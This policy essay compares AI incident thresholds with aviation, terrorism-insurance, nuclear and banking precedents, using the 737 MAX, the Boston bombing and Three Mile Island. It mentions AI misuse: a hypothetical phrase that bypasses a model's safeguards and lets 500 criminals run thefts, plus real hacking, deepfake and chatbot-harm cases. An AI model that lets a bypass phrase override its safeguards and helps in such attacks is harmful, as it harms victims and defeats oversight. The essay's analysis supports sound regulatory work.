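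Suppose a bank's payment app crashes three times in four months because of the same bug. Each crash costs €40,000 and affects a different 4% of customers, so no single crash counts as major. Together they cost €120,000 and affect 12% of customers, so the bank must report them together as a major incident. Advisera's *Article 4* reproduces a similar rule from an EU cybersecurity regulation that covers cloud providers, among others.

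A bank can apply such a rule because it sees both the crashes and the bug. With AI, the developer may see the misuse without seeing the resulting harm, and the victims don't see what caused it.

### A trial on ten AI cases

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tried a shared-cause rule on AI incidents. They wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response and applied them to ten cases, using the regulations in force in April 2026. One criterion requires immediate escalation of certain events, such as a model's help with a biological weapon, even if nobody has been hurt. Under another, assessors check whether an incident has the same root cause as earlier ones within a set period. If it does, they rate the severity of the whole group.

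Five of the ten cases qualified for escalation, two for a milder alert and three for no international response. A hacking campaign in which a group linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code qualified immediately, with no need to add anything up. Two others qualified only as groups:

- **Sexualised deepfakes.** Thousands of unconnected users had xAI's Grok make sexualised images of real people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point scale, and escalation requires a 4.
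- **Psychological harm from chatbots.** OpenAI disclosed that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Single conversations fell below the line.

Gomez and colleagues conclude that rules which assess incidents one at a time miss this kind of harm, and they criticise SB 53 for having no provision for adding incidents together. The logic is sound, but the trial is weak evidence for their rule. They wrote the criteria, chose the cases and did the scoring. They also report that neither group reached a 4 in any one category of harm when they used the scale's numerical descriptions. Each group scored 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to combine those scores, so escalating the groups took some judgement beyond the numbers. They did not test the rule on clusters of ordinary misuse to see how often it would raise a false alarm.

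Grouping also creates a problem for harms with no start or finish, such as psychological harm from chatbots, because a grouped incident would stay escalated forever. For such harms, Gomez and colleagues recommend copying banks, which compare fraud losses with a baseline and act when the losses exceed a set tolerance. The thousand frauds could be handled the same way, with a duty that applies when AI-run fraud rises unusually fast. This approach would require agreed categories of harm and continuous data, most of which only the developers have.

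### One flaw and 500 attacks

Suppose a certain phrase bypasses a model's safeguards. Over four months, 500 unconnected criminals use it to have the model break into company networks and steal without supervision. Each attack steals $3 million, for a total of $1.5 billion. The table shows whether these thefts meet a $1 billion cutoff under each counting rule.

| Rule | What it adds together | Largest total | Meets the cutoff? |
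|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws, on their likely reading | Nothing beyond one attack | $3 million | No |
| SB 53 as of July 2025 | One scheme or course of conduct | $3 million | Probably only if one gang were behind all the attacks |
| 72-hour clause | Attacks within three days | About $38 million, if evenly spread | No |
| Terrorism law's method | Attacks in a year that each exceed $5 million | $0 | No |
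| DORA's method | Attacks within six months with the same root cause | $1.5 billion | Yes |
| New York's June 2025 bill | All the harm the model enabled in certain ways | $1.5 billion | Yes, if the developer's role was large enough |

The single-event rule has several advantages. In most cases people will agree on what one attack is, and a developer can plan for a large attack in a way that it can't plan for "fraud". The rule also excludes ordinary misuse. A model that added only 2% to the estimated $80 billion a year lost to phishing and account theft would add $1.6 billion. If harm were totaled over a year instead, almost any popular model might count as catastrophic, and regulators could no longer use the label to decide which models to worry about.

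But the rule fits software badly, because every copy of a model has the same flaws. If a manufacturer sold a faulty valve to 500 factories and each had a small explosion, nobody would treat the explosions as unrelated. Like the military's matrix, the rule can also understate a hazard that is split into smaller ones. And the phrase that allowed 500 thefts might also get someone instructions for a nerve agent, so the thefts are evidence that a much worse harm is possible.

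The main difficulty with a shared-cause rule is that "root cause" can be defined very broadly. At a general enough level, all misuse has the same cause, which is that models follow instructions. Gomez and colleagues accept a shared capability as a root cause, which could group together every fraud that relies on a model's ability to write a convincing email.

A narrower version would add up only the harms that one repair could have prevented without removing an ability that honest customers need. Blocking the phrase would have stopped the 500 attacks, so they would count as one event. No such repair would stop a thousand frauds that depend on good writing, so those would count separately. Developers would dispute some cases, and the test would be awkward to apply to models that anyone can download, since the developer can't repair the copies. It still seems better than ignoring $1.5 billion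 in losses from one flaw just because each loss was small.

### Proving that the model contributed

Under all three state laws, the model must also "materially contribute" to the harm. SB 53 doesn't define the phrase, though its exclusion for publicly available information limits what counts.

Earlier bills had more specific tests. According to a 2024 analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version of SB 1047, the bill that California's governor later vetoed, covered harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access" to the model. New York's June 2025 bill counted harm inflicted by a person only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm. Gluck notes that the final law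 dropped this test.

Suppose a trained chemist kills 60 people with a nerve agent after a model corrects one step in the recipe. The chemist could have found the mistake alone in a month. Under the SB 1047 wording, the developer could argue that a month's delay isn't a significant difficulty. Under New York's earlier bill, the developer could also argue that mass murder is not the probable consequence of releasing a chatbot. The developer has a weaker argument under the enacted wording because the correction did help, but could still try to show that the correction was in a textbook.

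Gomez and colleagues discarded three cases, two of them because of questions about causation. One was an alleged ricin poisoning plot in India, where nobody had confirmed that AI was involved and the accused already knew some toxicology. The other matches the Tumbler Ridge shooting. They reasoned that OpenAI's system might have been used to detect the attacker but did not cause the attack.

Contribution to a group of harms is sometimes easier to prove than contribution to any one of them. In the example of the 500 attacks, the model carried out every theft, but some of the criminals would have succeeded with other tools. If crime records suggest that 300 of the thefts would have happened anyway, the flaw accounts for about 200, though nobody can say which. At $3 million each, those 200 thefts amount to $600 million of extra harm, which is below the cutoff, while all 500 total $1.5 billion.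 A law with a shared-cause rule would have to specify which figure counts.

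## Who decides that a line has been crossed

Even a clearly worded severity line has no effect until someone decides that a particular failure, attack or model has crossed it. For aircraft, the manufacturer decides and the FAA reviews the decision. The Treasury Secretary decides for American terrorism insurance, and a federal regulator decides for nuclear accidents. Events have tested all three arrangements.

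### How Boeing classified the MCAS failure

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, part of the tail. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a high reading from just one sensor was enough to activate MCAS. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

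Boeing had to classify the effect of unintended MCAS activation, and for normal flight it chose "major", two classes below catastrophic. The allowed probability was therefore 10,000 times higher than for a catastrophic failure. The rule against single failures that cause a catastrophe also did not apply, so a design that relied on one sensor could comply.

The classification depended on how pilots would react. Boeing assumed they would recognise the unwanted movement, counter it immediately without exceptional skill or strength, and follow a memorised procedure if it continued. CBS News reported that Boeing expected pilots to respond in about four seconds.

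Boeing tested these assumptions in a flight simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. That fault would also shake the control column and set off warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, so pilots would have to work out which problem to deal with first. After Boeing revised MCAS in 2016, pilots tried it again in the simulator, and the company kept the classification at major.

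However, Fortune (2020) reported that in 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an erroneous activation and concluded that the condition could be "catastrophic".

### What the FAA saw, and what followed

The FAA accepted Boeing's assessment. The safety analysis that the NTSB later examined did not mention the extra warnings. The FAA's guidance allowed Boeing's assumptions about pilots, and the agency had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees.

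In October 2018 an angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS, an automated flight-control function, pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight and landed safely after switching off the motor that moved the stabilizer.

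The FAA then told airlines to give pilots clearer instructions but let the aircraft keep flying. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the agency itself projected up to 15 more fatal accidents over the model's life if nobody corrected the problem. The FAA also concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could respond correctly within ten seconds.

Even that optimistic figure is hard to reconcile with the classification. If the sensor failed once in 100,000 flight hours, the limit for major failures, and one crew in 100 then lost control, the aircraft would crash once in 10 million hours. That is 100 times as often as the limit for catastrophic failures allows.

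In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar sensor fault and killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346. The NTSB found that the pilots on all three flights, including the one that landed safely, had not responded as Boeing assumed. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous warnings would affect pilots.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) made the most severe criticism, blaming Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Democratic staff wrote it without their Republican colleagues, but the NTSB, an independent agency, had already made the same criticism of Boeing's assumptions about pilots.

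Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* (2020) reports that an unfinished FAA review found Boeing had complied with every certification requirement, but implied that the assumptions about pilots' reaction times were wrong. An auditor who checked only compliance would therefore have approved the aircraft. The mistake was in classifying the failure as major, so everything Boeing did afterwards could be correct for that classification and still be far too weak.

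Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare the readings from both sensors and to activate only once each time they rise too high. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and it requires the FAA to approve the company employees who do certification work on its behalf.

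The NTSB had asked more specifically for manufacturers to consider every warning a crew might face and for the FAA to develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots. The FAA's 2024 guidance still lets a manufacturer assume that a crew will respond correctly once it has checked that they could. That is reasonable if the check is realistic, but Boeing also believed it had checked that crews could respond correctly.

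### The Boston bombing, which the Treasury never certified

The Treasury has not certified any attack since the terrorism insurance law took effect in 2002, as Webel (2025) told Congress in *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*. Certification came closest to a public test in April 2013, when two bombs at the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured hundreds.

Few people doubted that the Boston Marathon bombing was terrorism, but the law also requires more than $5 million in losses on certain kinds of business insurance. GAO's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2020) puts those losses at $2.1 million. About $22 million in health insurance claims did not count, according to Insurance Journal's *Mass. Regulator on Boston Bombing Claims, TRIA Reauthorization Effort* (2014). Most of the bombing's harm was to people, but the threshold measured damage to business property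 and similar losses.

The Treasury reviewed the Boston bombing internally but did not announce the review or its decision to go no further. *Treasury Hasn't Determined Boston Bombing Was 'Act of Terrorism' Under TRIA* (Insurance Journal, 2014) reported that, seventeen months after the bombing, the Treasury's official statement was still that the Secretary "has not determined" that there had been an act of terrorism. A business owner could not tell from this whether the Secretary had decided against certification or was still considering it.

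Whether the Treasury certified the event as terrorism mattered even though the losses were far too small for federal payments. Certification can let an insurer refuse a claim from a business that declined terrorism cover, while other policies cover terrorism only if the Treasury certifies it. Insurers told GAO that if the Treasury said nothing, they might not know whether to pay either kind of claim.

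Most Boston businesses probably benefited from the lack of certification. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that only 13.5% of 160 commercial claims came with separate terrorism cover, and no terrorism exclusion affected any of them. A lawyer quoted in Risk & Insurance's *Boston Bombing* called the outcome "a win for policyholders". But WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, reported that insurers had not paid claims under terrorism cover because the government did not consider the bombing terrorism. Businesses that had paid extra for terrorism cover could therefore be worse off than those that had not.

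The Treasury applied the $5 million minimum correctly but failed to tell anyone, which it could have fixed with a one-page notice. GAO recommended in 2020 that the Treasury announce when it is considering an attack for certification, and the Treasury agreed. The 90-day deadline in the House's 2026 renewal bill would not have helped in the Boston case, because the 90 days would start only with such an announcement.

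### Why Three Mile Island was not "extraordinary"

Under the Price-Anderson Act, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether a reactor accident is an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". An accident must pass two tests to qualify, and if it does, the operator loses most of its legal defences.

*Criterion I* in the Code of Federal Regulations concerns radiation. It is met if someone off the site received, or could have received, a whole-body dose of more than 20 rem, roughly 30 times what an average American now gets in a year from all sources. Separate limits apply to particular organs and to contaminated land.

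The second test concerns harm. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Criterion II* (1968) requires any one of the following: five deaths or hospital cases, $5 million of damage in total, $2.5 million of damage to one person, or at least $5,000 of damage to each of 50 or more people if the total reaches $1 million.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the governor advised some people living nearby to leave. More than a year later, the NRC (1980) ruled that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. It acknowledged that the accident was extraordinary "in ordinary parlance", but found that too little radiation had escaped to meet the definition.

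NRC staff estimated doses for a hypothetical person who kept moving to wherever exposure was highest, and even these were generally about a tenth of the limits. The highest dose to a real person was probably around 0.075 rem, less than 1% of the whole-body limit. Lawyers for local residents proposed a more extreme case, a child who stayed downwind at the site boundary for all 43 days of the iodine release, but the NRC rejected it as unrealistic.

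Because the accident had failed the first test, the NRC made no finding on the second. It noted that a reactor accident could force a large evacuation and cause heavy losses while releasing little radiation, a possibility the criteria were not really designed to cover. The NRC's *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000) reports that victims had received more than $70 million by 2000, mostly for evacuation costs. That is more than 14 times the $5 million in the second test. Victims were therefore compensated despite the refusal, although anyone who sued had to do so under ordinary state law.

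The NRC said in 1980 that the criteria needed review, and in 1985 it proposed three alternatives, two of which would have cut the whole-body limit from 20 rem to 5. In 2000 it withdrew all three and kept the original criteria, arguing that Congress had meant the label for accidents with both a large release and large damage. In the same decision, the NRC also rejected a petition that the advocacy group Public Citizen had filed in July 1979. Public Citizen criticized the decision in *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000).

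The NRC seems to have applied its rules correctly, and the law did require both tests. But an event can easily fall short of a threshold that has several conditions. The state AI laws have even more conditions, and a disaster that everyone calls catastrophic could fall outside them by failing any one.

### The case for discretion

In *The Process for Certifying an "Act of Terrorism"* (2015), the U.S. Department of the Treasury defended its freedom to take its time over certification. Investigators may need months to establish who carried out an attack and why, and insurers' losses also take time to become clear. One insurance data company told the Treasury that it needs at least six months to estimate injured workers' claims with fairly high confidence. The Secretary's decision is final and no court can review it, so a strict deadline could make a mistake permanent. Suppose insurers report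 $4.5 million in losses after 60 days, and late claims then raise the total to $6 million. A Secretary who had to decide on day 60 would have to refuse certification permanently because losses were still below the required minimum.

This is a good argument against a rigid deadline, but few people had asked for one. Seven of the nine comments the Treasury received favoured some kind of time limit, and most of those who wanted one also accepted extensions. The risk managers' association RIMS, for example, proposed 60 to 90 days, according to Insurance Journal (2015). Britain's Treasury has 21 days to decide once Pool Re asks it to. GAO says British officials chose that period to give police enough time while getting claims paid quickly.

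The NRC used discretion better in 1980. It treated its radiation limits as a guide to what "substantial" meant, because off-site measurements are always uncertain. If a realistic estimate had been in the tens of rem, the NRC would have counted the test as met, even if the figure was slightly under the limit. It would not rely on an extreme scenario to meet the test, and it said that unlimited discretion would defeat the purpose of setting criteria in advance. It also published its calculations and held a public hearing, so critics could identify exactly what they disagreed with.

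Whoever has discretion may also make no decision. NRC's *Determination of extraordinary nuclear occurrence* (1968) has an explicit rule for what happens then.

| Decision | Who makes it | Time limit | If nobody makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of an aircraft failure | The manufacturer, subject to FAA review | None, but it comes before approval | The FAA does not approve the design |
| Terrorism certification | The Treasury Secretary | None | The federal backstop pays nothing |
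| Extraordinary nuclear occurrence | The NRC | 90 days after public notice, unless the NRC extends it | The accident does not qualify |
| AI capability threshold | Usually the developer | Whatever the developer sets | The developer can release the model without the extra safeguards |

Aviation is the only one of the four in which delay leads to the more cautious outcome. A manufacturer can't sell an aircraft until it has finished the classification, while an AI developer can carry on as before if it never finds that a threshold has been crossed.

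### Who judges AI models

AI developers mostly set their own thresholds, run their own tests and decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a line. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 12 companies' safety policies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Nine policies had capability thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development.

California's SB 53 leaves this arrangement largely in place. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, failing to report an incident or making certain false statements about risk. The law sets no shared limit on risk, so there is no penalty for exceeding one. For the smallest company that the law treats as large, with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue.

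The law can also punish the more careful of two companies. Suppose one developer promises extra safeguards for any model that completes a simulated cyberattack in one trial out of ten, and a competitor sets its threshold at nine out of ten. If both then release models that succeed in five trials out of ten, and neither adds the safeguards, only the first developer has broken the law, although the models are equally dangerous. That developer would have good reason to make a vaguer promise next time.

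Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An outside auditor could check whether a company ran the tests it described and acted on the results. But an audit that only compares a company's conduct with its own framework could repeat the problem with the 737 MAX, where Boeing put a failure in the wrong class and then met the requirements for that class.

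### Self-assessment against outside assessment

There are two strong arguments for letting developers judge their own models: they know far more about the models than anyone else, and they can act quickly. The NRC took almost nine months to make its determination on Three Mile Island, and a leading AI model may have a successor in that time. Developers also sometimes reach conclusions that are inconvenient for them, as OpenAI did when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical.

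The 737 MAX shows the limits of the argument from knowledge. Boeing knew more about MCAS than the FAA did, and one of its pilots had already identified the danger, but that knowledge did not change the classification. A more severe classification would have required more design work on an aircraft that, according to House investigators, Boeing was under pressure to produce. An AI developer that finds that a threshold has been crossed may similarly have to delay a release while competitors go ahead. Anterola and colleagues add that if one company adopts a weaker or less checkable threshold, others face pressure to match it.

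Test conditions can matter as much as the tester's honesty. Boeing left the faulty sensor out of its simulations, and an AI developer can get a reassuring result by running too few trials. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a common minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring it. Companies could still set stricter thresholds, and outsiders could compare and audit the results even before any government body had the power to enforce the thresholds.

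Outside assessors have weaknesses too. The FAA accepted Boeing's classification using information that Boeing supplied. The Treasury, which had no product to sell, also left Boston's businesses uncertain. An AI auditor paid by the developer may be reluctant to risk losing the client, and one that sees only the results the developer chooses would be in much the same position as the FAA.

The conflict of interest still seems the more serious problem, because even a competent developer can't remove it, whereas better access and deadlines can fix much of what goes wrong with outside assessment. A sensible division of work would have the developer provide the model, its data and a proposed classification. An outside body would then choose the test conditions, publish its decision and reasons within a few weeks, and require the stricter safeguards until it had decided. This would delay each release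 somewhat, and the outside body would need staff who understand the models well enough to notice what a developer has left out of its tests.
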